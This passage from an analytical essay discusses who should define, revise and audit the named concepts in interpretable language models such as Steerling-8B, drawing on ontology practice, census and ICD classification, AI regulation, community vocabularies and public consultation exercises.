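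A language model has far more labels. Guide Labs labelled about 11 billion chunks of text for Steerling-8B. If one in 10,000 mentioned abuse in relationships, that would be 1.1 million chunks, and a person checking one a minute would need about nine years of full-time work. In practice, the developer would have people label a sample, train an annotator model on it and accept some errors.

Next, each new concept needs its own embedding. In a toy example with invented numbers, the old concept has the embedding (2, 2), where the first number favours words such as "husband" and the second favours words such as "nurse". If the developer copies this embedding to both new concepts, turning down partner abuse will suppress "nurse" as much as "husband". The developer might instead use (3, 1) for partners and (1, 3) for carers.

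In a passage about a violent husband, the old concept scored 0.8 and contributed 0.8 × (2, 2) = (1.6, 1.6). The new partner concept also scores 0.8 and contributes (2.4, 0.8). If the hidden state stays the same, the residual changes by (−0.8, +0.8), which exactly cancels the difference, so the model writes what it would have written before. The explanation has improved, but the output changes only if somebody steers the model or trains it further.

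The old thresholds may stop working too. Suppose the old concept alerted the charity at a probability of 0.5, and an ambiguous message has a 0.6 probability of describing abuse. The new classifier splits this into 0.35 for abuse by a partner and 0.25 for abuse by a carer. Neither reaches 0.5, so the message no longer alerts the charity. The developer could lower both thresholds, or keep a broader concept that adds the two probabilities. The charity might also want different thresholds if missing one kind of abuse is more dangerous than missing the other.

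Past audits are the hardest to repair. If last year's report counted 400 answers about abuse in relationships, nobody can divide that count between the two replacement concepts unless the developer kept the answers. Rescoring them with the retrained model may also change the total, as happened when researchers rescored old prompts with a later version of Perspective. *Ten Simple Rules for Selecting a Bio-ontology* recommends vocabularies that keep their earlier versions available, so that people can reproduce past analyses. A model developer would need to keep the old weights and annotator as well as the old list of concepts. If a test showed that turning down the original concept was safe, the developer would need to repeat it for both replacements.

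### Which habits carry over to a trained model

Most of ontology engineers' record-keeping would transfer easily to AI models because it is only text. A developer could give each concept a permanent identifier, number each release of the list, keep retired concepts on file and add notes about disputed definitions. Someone comparing two audits could then see whether "abuse" meant the same thing in both.

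Changing what a concept covers is much harder. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* describes monthly releases, and anyone who downloads the latest one gets the current terms. But Steerling-8B learned its concepts by training on 1.35 trillion tokens. A developer might freeze the main network and train only the two new concepts, which would take far less computation. This would work only if the hidden state already distinguished carers from partners in accounts of abuse. Otherwise the developer would have to train more of the model or wait for the next one.

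An ontology can also influence a model that has no concept list. According to Aleksander and colleagues, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative used the Gene Ontology to reward correct answers when training rBio, a language model for biology. If curators later retire a term as misleading, they can warn the vocabulary's users, but rBio will already have learned from it.

Competency questions are therefore more useful to a model developer than to a database editor, who can fix a bad category later. If the developer had checked the list against the charity's questions before training, someone would still have had to relabel text to separate carers from partners, but no one would have had to retrain a model or redo an audit.

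## Should developers, experts or governments decide?

A charity can ask for "Abuse in relationships" to be split into two concepts, but at present only the developer can approve the change. Subject experts and elected governments also have a claim to that power.

### Developers

The case for leaving the decision with developers is mainly practical. They know how they made the labels, they can test whether a new concept works, and they can act quickly. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini was drawing Vikings and popes of various races and both sexes. Within days, Google stopped it from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google executive, explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. Outsiders could hardly have diagnosed the fault that fast. The repair took longer, and Google began to restore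 pictures of people only about six months later.

Companies also argue that responsibility should go with control. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, drafted a rule that would have made contractors responsible for AI models that other companies built. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), the software company Palantir called this "fundamentally flawed and irrational", and a trade coalition wrote that contractors can't guarantee the neutrality of models they don't control. By the same reasoning, a developer who has to pay for the harm a concept causes should be free to change it.

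But developers answer mainly to their owners and customers. When a landlord buys software to score tenants' messages, the customer is the landlord, not the tenants. If the scores are unfair to some tenants, the landlord may never notice, and the tenants can't sue over a score they don't know about. A missing concept gives people nothing as obvious to complain about as Gemini's mistakes, which were pictures that anyone could share.

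Defenders of developers can reply that customers who dislike one list can buy a model that uses another, whereas a mistake in an official list would affect everyone. This would be more convincing if there were many lists to choose from, but few companies have built a language model around a large concept vocabulary, and newcomers may reuse FineWeb Atlas.

### Experts

Experts can offer research methods and a definition that stays the same across organisations. The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on them for its International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals and insurers around the world use to record diagnoses. The tenth edition listed "transsexualism" among mental and behavioural disorders. The eleventh, which WHO's member states adopted in 2019 and which took effect in 2022, replaced it with "gender incongruence" in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health.

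ICD-11 changed the concept's name, its place in the hierarchy and who it covers. It defines gender incongruence as a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex. Someone can meet that definition without being distressed.

Part of the evidence came from a study of 250 transgender adults at a clinic in Mexico City. Researchers asked them about their adolescence and found that social rejection and violence predicted distress better than gender incongruence did. The participants recalled events from years earlier, so the study can't prove what caused the distress, but it counts against treating distress as an inherent part of gender incongruence. WHO also concluded that calling gender incongruence a mental disorder caused stigma. It kept a diagnosis because people who want hormones or surgery often need one before a health system will pay for treatment.

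The objection is that somebody has to choose the experts. A psychiatrist knows about patients who sought help, but perhaps much less about transgender people who never did. Expert bodies can also reach different answers. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association replaced "gender identity disorder" in its manual with "gender dysphoria", which requires distress or impairment and is still a mental disorder. The association's answer differed partly because its manual contains only mental disorders, so it had no other chapter to move the diagnosis to. If it had deleted the diagnosis, patients could have lost their insurance cover.

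WHO's separate diagnosis for children was more controversial. Many transgender groups opposed it because children don't receive hormones or surgery before puberty, so a diagnosis might bring stigma with little benefit. They suggested recording visits under the ICD's codes for check-ups and other contacts with health services. Supporters thought a diagnosis would encourage research and help children get counselling. Specialists in transgender health were divided too.

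Experts can still be useful when they disagree, provided they separate their findings from their value judgments. A panel could tell a developer that one label combines two conditions with different causes. It would have less authority to decide whether the benefit of insurance cover outweighs the stigma of a diagnosis. Even WHO's experts didn't make the final decision, since governments voted to adopt the new edition.

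### Governments

Governments have public authority, which companies and professional bodies lack. US federal agencies share a minimum set of categories for race and ethnicity, so researchers can compare a school survey with a hospital survey. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced the categories in 1977, largely to help agencies enforce civil rights laws. OMB (2024) revised them for the second time, describing them as "sociopolitical constructs" rather than biological groups.

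By 2020, the US government's race and ethnicity categories suited many people badly. Forms asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, and in that year's census, 43.5 percent of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million, either gave no race or were counted only as "Some Other Race". Staff from 35 federal agencies reviewed the categories and published proposals in January 2023. They received over 20,000 comments and scheduled 94 listening sessions, and about 3,350 people joined online town halls. They also had the results of a 2015 Census Bureau test that covered 1.2 million homes.

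OMB combined the two questions into one and added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the old standard had counted as white. Some commenters wanted the new category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. The 2015 test had included forms with and without the category.

| Group | Form without the new category | Form with the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 90.8% chose White | 79.0% chose White, 12.6% the new category |
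| Somali | 96.2% chose Black | 94.2% chose Black, 0% the new category |
| Sudanese | 98.4% chose Black | 87.2% chose Black, 8.0% the new category |

OMB therefore didn't list the three groups as examples, and called for more research. The test is better evidence of how people identify than the comments are, because people who write to government departments aren't typical. But it doesn't fully settle where the boundary should be, because more Armenians might choose the category if the form gave "Armenian" as an example.

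Other commenters feared that a single question would lead Afro-Latino people to tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The 2015 test found no significant effect on their numbers. But in later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only that box, despite having chosen both categories during recruitment. OMB adopted the single question anyway and made the problem a priority for research. Anyone who disagrees can read the objection, the evidence and OMB's reasons, but no one can do the same for the merges in Steerling-8B's list.

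The main danger of government control is that a new government can delay or reverse earlier decisions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) makes the final decision on race and ethnicity categories, whatever its experts recommend (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). President Trump's OMB has twice postponed the deadline for agencies to submit plans for using the new categories, most recently to March 2027 (OMB, 2026). In May 2026, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use them in the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual survey, and went back to the 1997 categories. It made this change in a supplement to a routine notice, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

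The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, opposes the 2024 categories. It argues that sorting citizens by race is the basis of state-sanctioned racism, and that finer categories generate more grievances. Denice Ross, who oversaw the revision as US Chief Data Scientist, told Talking Points Memo that its methods would "survive any review". The methods may well be sound, but that doesn't address the objection that the government shouldn't classify people by race at all.

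In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race in the 2030 census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that a count used to allocate seats in Congress should be "colorblind". The proposal had attracted more than 108,000 comments by early November, according to *لأول مرة منذ 236 عاماً* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم.

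Supporters of government control can reply that elections are supposed to change policy, and that the Census Bureau at least had to publish its census proposal and invite comments. A company can change its list without doing either. The reply is weaker for the American Community Survey, where the bureau took only a few lines to set aside the result of a long public process.

### Banning a use

Governments can also restrict uses of a concept without deciding whether it belongs on a list. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company that breaks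 these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the ban on inferring emotions. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the systems may be unreliable, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be judging. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre can't use voice recognition to track its staff's emotions but may use it to detect angry customers. The concept and the doubt about its reliability are the same in both cases, and the difference is mainly in who could suffer for a wrong score.

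The ban on inferring emotions covers only biometric data, and according to the guidelines it doesn't apply to analysing written text. Article 5 therefore bars an employer from using a camera to score a worker's face for anger, but not from scoring her emails with a language model's tone concepts. Other laws, such as data protection rules, might prohibit that.

Restricting how a concept is used keeps it available for harmless purposes. Such a restriction is harder to enforce than a rule about which concepts a model may include, because an inspector has to find out what a company does with the model's concept scores. A published list of concepts would at least show the inspector which scores to ask about.

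### The US order on "woke AI"

A readable list of concepts could also help a censor. An official who dislikes an idea could search the list for it and order the developer to remove it, whereas with an opaque model the official can only complain about the answers.

The US government has already objected to particular concepts. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a destructive ideology that can make AI less accurate. The concepts it associates with DEI include "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Its examples include a model, apparently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and another that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people. The concern about accuracy is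 reasonable, and Google had admitted that Gemini's pictures were wrong.

The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into their outputs unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or test results. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where possible. The order doesn't require developers to delete concepts or retrain models.

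But the order objects to the "incorporation" of these concepts, so a cautious vendor might read it more broadly. A model needs a concept of systemic racism to summarise a book that attacks or defends the idea. An official checking for bias should want the concept on the list, since its score could help show when the idea had influenced an answer. A company bidding for a federal contract might still drop the concept to avoid an argument.

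The guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), mostly requires documentation. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. The guidance's statement of the neutrality principle leaves out the order's reference to DEI. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

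GSA's first draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further. It named DEI as an example of a dogma and barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies, though it said this didn't require vendors to retrain models or change their weights.

GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had by then removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend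 its use at any time.

Those powers could lead a vendor to change its concept list without being ordered to. Under the first draft, GSA didn't have to show vendors its tests. A vendor that could lose a contract over a test it can't see has a reason to remove anything an official might dislike.

### China's content rules

China's rules go beyond government purchases. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They prohibit content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the state, or that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other traits. The government presents the rules as a way to protect national security and the public while encouraging the industry. Companies and universities can develop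 models outside these rules if they don't offer them to the public.

A technical document from 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them. Providers need at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set of questions and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set has to cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing all political questions.

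The rules affect training data as well as answers, since providers must reject a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. But they don't require anyone to delete a concept from a model. Deletion could make compliance harder, because a system has to recognise a question about separatism before it can refuse it. Retraining without the concept also might not remove the information, which can leak into other concepts.

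A censor with access to a legible model would therefore do better to keep "separatism" on the list and turn it down in every answer. This would also be harder for outsiders to notice, because they could spot a deleted concept by comparing two versions of the list, but a concept that the developer had turned down would still be there.

Opaque models can be censored too. Chinese chatbots already refuse some political questions without using a published concept list. Such a list would mainly make censorship easier and more precise. Developers could counter some of this by publishing their default settings with the list and recording who asked for each change, but a government that wanted to hide its requests could forbid that.

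### Should a model have demographic concepts?

Steerling-8B's list of concepts includes 38 demographic labels that Guide Labs wrote by hand. Deleting such labels makes discrimination harder to detect, but keeping them makes it easier to profile people.

Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort 1,000 job applications, half from men and half from women. It invites 300 men (60 percent) and 200 women (40 percent) to interview. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate suggests possible discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Here the women's rate is only two-thirds of the men's. If nobody knew which applicants were women, the employer could report only that it had invited half of all applicants.

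The employer might use the model's Female concept to work out who is a woman. Suppose the concept is wrong about a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women, and that these errors are unrelated to who gets an interview. The group labelled male then contains 375 men and 125 women. Of these, 225 men and 50 women get interviews, which is 55 percent of the group. In the group labelled female, 45 percent get interviews. The ratio rises to 45/55, or 0.82, so the employer passes.

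These errors hide the discrimination without protecting anyone from it. A recruiter who wanted to exclude women could use the same scores to reject everyone labelled female, which would shut out 375 women and, by mistake, 125 men.

Governments have misused demographic data. In 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the Army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the Army plan their removal to camps. Talking Points Memo describes how politicians use data on race to draw voting districts to their advantage, while civil rights lawyers use it to challenge discriminatory maps. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, opposes the 2030 census proposal partly because its voting rights cases depend on reliable census data.

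Rules for reporting on workers have also loosened. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Replace Order Requiring Agency Affirmative Action Plans* (2026) reports that the EEOC, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has let federal agencies limit what they disclose about their workers' race, sex and ethnicity.

The dilemma is easier to manage because an audit needs totals for a group, while profiling needs information about a particular person. The employer could ask applicants to state their own sex and ethnicity, hide the answers from recruiters and give an auditor only the data needed for the totals. This would also be more accurate than guessing from an application. Self-identification has been the preferred method in US standards since 1997. The 1977 version directed agencies to classify people of mixed race by how their community recognised them, a test uncomfortably similar to the "general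 acceptance" that apartheid officials used. A language model that labels someone female because of how she writes also classifies her without asking her.

EU lawmakers drew a similar distinction. The AI Act's ban on inferring sensitive traits (Article 5) doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which developers may need to do to check that every group is represented. As adopted in 2024, the Act also let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

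Self-identification won't work for every audit. Some people prefer not to answer, and a chatbot company usually doesn't know its users' ethnicity. The company could write pairs of test messages that differ only in dialect and compare the chatbot's answers, without guessing anything about real users. But it would find only the biases it thought to test for. To look for others in real conversations, it might need demographic concepts, and it would have to keep each user's scores on those concepts away from staff who make decisions about users.

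A developer can enforce that separation on its own service, but not on copies of the model. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B's weights, so anyone can run private messages through the model and read the demographic scores. Only the law could stop them, and Article 5's ban on inferring sensitive traits doesn't apply to written text.

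## Can the people affected, or the users, decide?

When a language model labels a woman female because of how she writes, she usually has no say in what the label means, whether a developer, a panel of experts or a government decides. Some librarians have let the people a vocabulary describes write it themselves.

### Vocabularies that communities write

The Homosaurus is a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms that libraries and archives use alongside the Library of Congress's headings. It grew out of a list of Dutch keywords that staff at a documentation centre in Amsterdam began in 1982. *Building and sustaining the Homosaurus, an inclusive LGBTQ+ linked data vocabulary* (St-Amour, Adolpho and colleagues, 2026) explains how it gains new terms. Anyone can suggest one through the website or by email. The English-language committee considers how widely LGBTQ+ communities use the term, how relevant it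 is and whether mainstream vocabularies already cover it properly. A member drafts a label, a definition and links to other terms, and the whole committee must approve the draft. Committees for the other languages then review it before the next twice-yearly release.

St-Amour and colleagues belong to the project but are open about its weaknesses. The early list reflected one archive's holdings and covered white gay men best. An editorial board of eight to ten people took over in 2016 and eventually decided that its structure didn't reflect the project's values. A collective of more than 40 people in nine countries replaced it in late 2025. New terms no longer have to start in English, although most of the other committees still mainly translate English ones.

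The people who vote on Homosaurus terms aren't a cross-section of LGBTQ+ people, either. Most of the old board members with biographies on the Homosaurus website are librarians, archivists or academics. A gay man who has never worked in a library can suggest a term, but he is much less likely to vote on it.

More than 150 institutions say they use the Homosaurus, but the total is unknown because nobody has to report using it. The project is fragile. In April 2025, the Trump administration cancelled a federal grant for a Spanish version, though the team finished it anyway.

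Ngā Upoko Tukutuku is a list of subject headings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Before anyone wrote the headings, a researcher held group interviews in six places with students, university staff and library users, according to Te Rōpū Whakahau's *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku provides ubiquitous access to taonga* (2015). Te Rōpū Whakahau, an association of Māori library workers, oversees the list with the National Library of New Zealand and LIANZA, the country's general library association. The three appoint a working group, which should include at least four contributors of te reo Māori, according to the National Library's *Te Whakakaokao*. Anyone can email a request, in English if they don't know the Māori word.

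The working group does more than translate when it writes a heading. For "war canoe", it chose "waka taua", placed it under "waka" (canoes and other vehicles), linked it to related terms and recorded a tribal dialect form, according to Open Shelf's *He reo e kōrerotia ana. He reo ka ora* (2018). The group also publishes reasons for some of its decisions. The National Library of New Zealand's *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku Māori Metadata Update* (2026) explains that the group moved "whakahaere rawa" (resource management) from the environment to the economy because "rawa" usually refers to economic resources, and the group thought a phrase implying a transaction didn't suit care for the natural world. The group also said that "mana wahine", a term for the female element, shouldn't apply to contemporary Western feminism, and it created a separate heading for women's rights movements. A pipeline that merged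 concepts with similar descriptions might well have combined the two.

The National Library adds Ngā Upoko Tukutuku headings to every work in Māori or about Māori. Te Rōpū Whakahau thinks libraries should add them to everything, because children who grow up speaking Māori will want to read about other subjects too. The 2026 update, for example, includes a heading for giraffes. Bryant (2015), in *Whāia te mātauranga*, found little published research on how widely libraries use the headings. In a survey of 208 people for LIANZA's *New Zealand-based cataloguing paper* (2025), those who had trained on overseas courses said the most obvious gap was the lack of teaching about the headings.

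These projects show that communities can define concepts carefully and keep doing so for years. Unless a developer paid for their help, the work would fall on a few volunteers. *Fear and Burnout At the Interface of Librarianship and Māori Knowledge* (Oxborrow Vambe, 2026) found that Māori librarians already do extra work because some colleagues avoid tasks that involve Māori culture. A community may also refuse to take part. The licence in the National Library of New Zealand's *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku metadata* forbids commercial use and altered versions, so an AI company would probably need permission to train a product on the headings.

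Community control also suits some concepts better than others. Māori speakers have good reason to want an accurate heading for a war canoe, but a group that praises terrorist attacks has a motive to prefer a definition of "extremist" that leaves it out. "Abuse in relationships" describes both victims and the people they accuse. Both groups should be able to comment on the definition, but neither can fairly decide it alone.

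### Asking the public for rules

AI companies have mostly consulted samples of the general public. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that the training method couldn't meet.

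The researchers then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted and gave each statement a score:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Here P(agree | group A) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with the statement. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own set of principles. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They reworded the statements as instructions and trained a chatbot to prefer answers that followed them.

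*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The score gives some protection against that. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95 percent of A and half of B agree with a statement. Overall, 80 percent of people agree, but the statement scores only 0.475 and fails. However, the score protects only the groups that the sorting finds. Deaf signers would be a tiny part of one group or the other, so their objections would hardly change the score.

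The chatbot trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the chatbot followed its principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about accessibility, to those it used for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced its 2023 principles with a 79-page document, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

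For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI chose the prompts, decided which changes to the rules to adopt, and didn't check the final wording with the participants.

Consultations like these take time, so researchers have tried having AI agents speak for people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested this with 746 participants. They preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative also had more influence, so people who were good at writing prompts could gain an advantage.

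None of these exercises let the public define a model's concepts. Anthropic invited people to ["Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"] and showed them sample statements, including one that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. People who disagree about which remarks are racist could all vote for that rule. This vagueness may help explain why participants agreed so often. OpenAI came closer by letting people write their own criteria for a good answer, which could reveal what someone means by "respectful", but it used those criteria to revise its rules rather than to define the model's concepts.

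A developer could instead show people a set of passages, ask which ones describe abuse, and train the concept on their answers. To find concepts missing from the model, the developer would need to ask a more open question. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) argues that evaluations of AI should draw on what people report about their own experiences with it. A collection of such reports might reveal a harm before anyone had a name for it.

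### When majority votes contradict each other

Even if a developer asks the right people about each concept, combining their answers can produce a decision that most of them reject. Suppose a platform removes a post only if it both targets and demeans a protected group. Three judges consider a post.

| | Targets a protected group? | Demeans it? | Remove the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
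| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The platform removes the post if it counts votes on each concept and then applies its rule, but keeps it if it counts the judges' overall verdicts, even though each judge is consistent. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods that accept any consistent set of judgments from each judge, treat all judges equally and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. When the questions are linked as these are, no such method always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.

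A concept bottleneck model that learns from majority labels has the same problem. The post is labeled "yes" for both concepts in training, and the part of the model that applies the rule removes it. Recording the size of each majority doesn't solve this. Suppose A and B had said yes to both questions and C had said no to both. Each concept would still get two of three votes, but most judges would now want the post removed. A model that learns only the totals can't distinguish the two cases.

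How often this matters depends on how much people disagree. If three judges answered both questions at random, voting by concept would remove a quarter of all posts, and in three-eighths of those removals, most of the judges would have kept the post. With three concepts, that proportion would rise to about two-thirds. Real judges agree far more often, so these figures are close to a worst case, but the risk rises with the number of disputed concepts a rule combines.

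One remedy is to require a larger majority. If more than three-quarters of judges must affirm each of two concepts, fewer than a quarter can reject the first and fewer than a quarter can reject the second, so more than half accept both. The same guarantee for ten concepts would require more than 95 percent agreement on each. The platform would then keep many posts that most judges wanted to remove.

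A simpler option would be to ask every judge for an overall verdict as well, and send a post to a human reviewer when the two methods disagree, but the reviewer still has to choose between them. If the reviewer follows the concept votes, the platform can apply its written rule consistently, but in the example only one judge in three accepts the full reason for removing the post. Following the verdicts respects what most judges wanted, but the platform then has to explain why it kept a post that broke its rule according to the concept votes.

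### Letting users choose their own vocabulary

People who disagree about a concept could use different lists instead of voting on it. Bluesky, a social network, has let anyone run a labelling service since 2024. A service attaches labels to posts or accounts, and its subscribers choose whether each label hides the content, adds a warning or does nothing. For example, one service labels screenshots from other social networks. Users of Bluesky's official app can add to the company's own moderation but can't opt out of it.

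A chatbot company could let each group of users define its own concepts. A charity and a hospital could each use their own definition of abuse, and Deaf users could choose whether "hearing loss" belonged under "disability". Nobody would have to win a vote, and a badly written list of concepts would affect only the people who chose it. Clarity, Guide Labs' chat service, doesn't let users redefine concepts. A classifier that reads a written policy could apply each group's definition to the chatbot's answers, but it wouldn't change the concepts the chatbot uses to write them.

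Choice works best when the person choosing is also the person affected. On Bluesky, a service can label people who have never subscribed to it, and if they appeal, the same service decides the appeal. A landlord who picked a vocabulary for scoring tenants' messages would be choosing it for the tenants. Many people may not choose even when they can. In the studies of emails and sparrows, about a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did, even though there were only six. With 33,000 concepts, most users would probably keep the default list, so whoever wrote it would have most of the influence.

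Separate vocabularies also make audits harder to compare. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 answers about relationships and finds that 60 excuse abuse under the charity's broad definition, but only 20 do under the hospital's narrower one. A second developer reports 40 under its own definition. A regulator can't tell which chatbot is safer, and each developer has a reason to pick the definition that gives the lowest number.

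The best compromise is probably a small set of shared concepts for audits, with users free to choose the rest. For example, every developer would test its model against the same definition of abuse, even if its customers used other definitions. This resembles Bluesky's common minimum and the shared core that Ranucci and colleagues proposed for the EU's moderation categories. Somebody would still have to write the shared definitions, which would also apply to people who disagree with them.

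### What any decision-maker owes the public

Norman Daniels and James Sabin considered a similar problem in American health care in the 1990s. Insurers had to decide which expensive treatments to cover, and no principle that everyone accepted could settle the hard cases. Daniels and Sabin argued that people who disagree with a decision may still have reason to accept it if the process meets four conditions, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*. The conditions could apply to a concept list whether a company, a panel of experts, a government or a community wrote it.

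| Condition | For a health insurer | For the owner of a concept list |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish decisions and the reasons for them | Publish definitions, thresholds and a log of changes, and report how much output no named concept explains |
| Relevance | Use reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money | Justify disputed names, merges and boundaries by what they do for the people who use the list or whom it describes |
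| Appeal | Let patients challenge decisions, and revise them when new evidence appears | Let outsiders challenge a definition or a label, and reply by a fixed date |
| Enforcement | Make sure that the insurer meets the other conditions | Let an independent auditor check, with a penalty for failure |

A change log takes little work to keep. Homosaurus (2025) publishes one that lists every revision, such as the change from "Female sex workers" to "Women sex workers", with the old name kept as an alternative. The Māori working group's notes are more useful in one respect, because they explain why a term moved. A model's change log should also record when the developer retrained the model to match a new definition.

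The developer should report separately how much of the output depends on concepts that nobody named in advance. Using the quantities in Guide Labs' own formula, this is

unnamed share = (|û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Under Guide Labs' measure, concepts explained 56 percent of the score in the toy example about savings. The unnamed share, (1.0 + 2.2)/5 or 64 percent, better indicates how much a committee in charge of the named concepts could miss. A low unnamed share would be reassuring only if the developer had also tested for leakage.

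The relevance condition would rule out some explanations. Saying that two concepts' descriptions had a similarity above 0.85 explains how a pipeline merged them, but not why users are better off with one concept. The possibility that an official might object is a poor reason to delete a concept from a public list. If a hospital wants "abuse" to mean bodily harm because it needs to predict injuries, the charity can understand that reason, even if it still wants a broader definition. Critics of Daniels and Sabin reply that people also disagree about who is fair-minded and which reasons are relevant. People plainly do when the subject is abortion. Publishing the reasons won't resolve that disagreement, but it gives opponents something specific to challenge.

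Appeals are harder to arrange for a model than for an insurer, because most people never learn that a model has labelled their writing, whereas a patient knows when an insurer has refused to pay. Charities and researchers should therefore be able to appeal on other people's behalf. Even if an appeal succeeds, the correction may have to wait for the next round of training. In the meantime, the developer could add a warning to the concept's semantic card and forbid customers to use its score in decisions about people.

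Without enforcement, a developer could promise all of this and later quietly stop doing it. A regulator or a customer's contract could require an outside audit in which the auditor picks concepts at random, checks whether they match their published definitions and tests what happens when someone reduces their influence. A government would be safer enforcing these procedures than approving the concepts, because approval carries a risk of censorship. An official might still abuse the power to audit, but a public log would make that easier to notice.

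The four conditions don't guarantee that anyone affected takes part. A company could publish its reasons, hear appeals and pass every audit while its own staff made all the decisions. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that AI governance must be representative as well as transparent and accountable. For a concept that describes a group of people, it would be reasonable to require that members of the group help write the definition and that the log record any objections the developer rejected.

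A panel could not realistically review a whole list of concepts. At half an hour per label, Steerling-8B's 33,732 labels would take more than nine years of full-time work. The 126 labels for tone, demographics and alignment that Guide Labs wrote by hand would take 63 hours. A developer could have the panel start with those, then add any concept that a customer wanted to use in decisions about people, and leave technical concepts such as "Acceleration" to specialists such as physicists.
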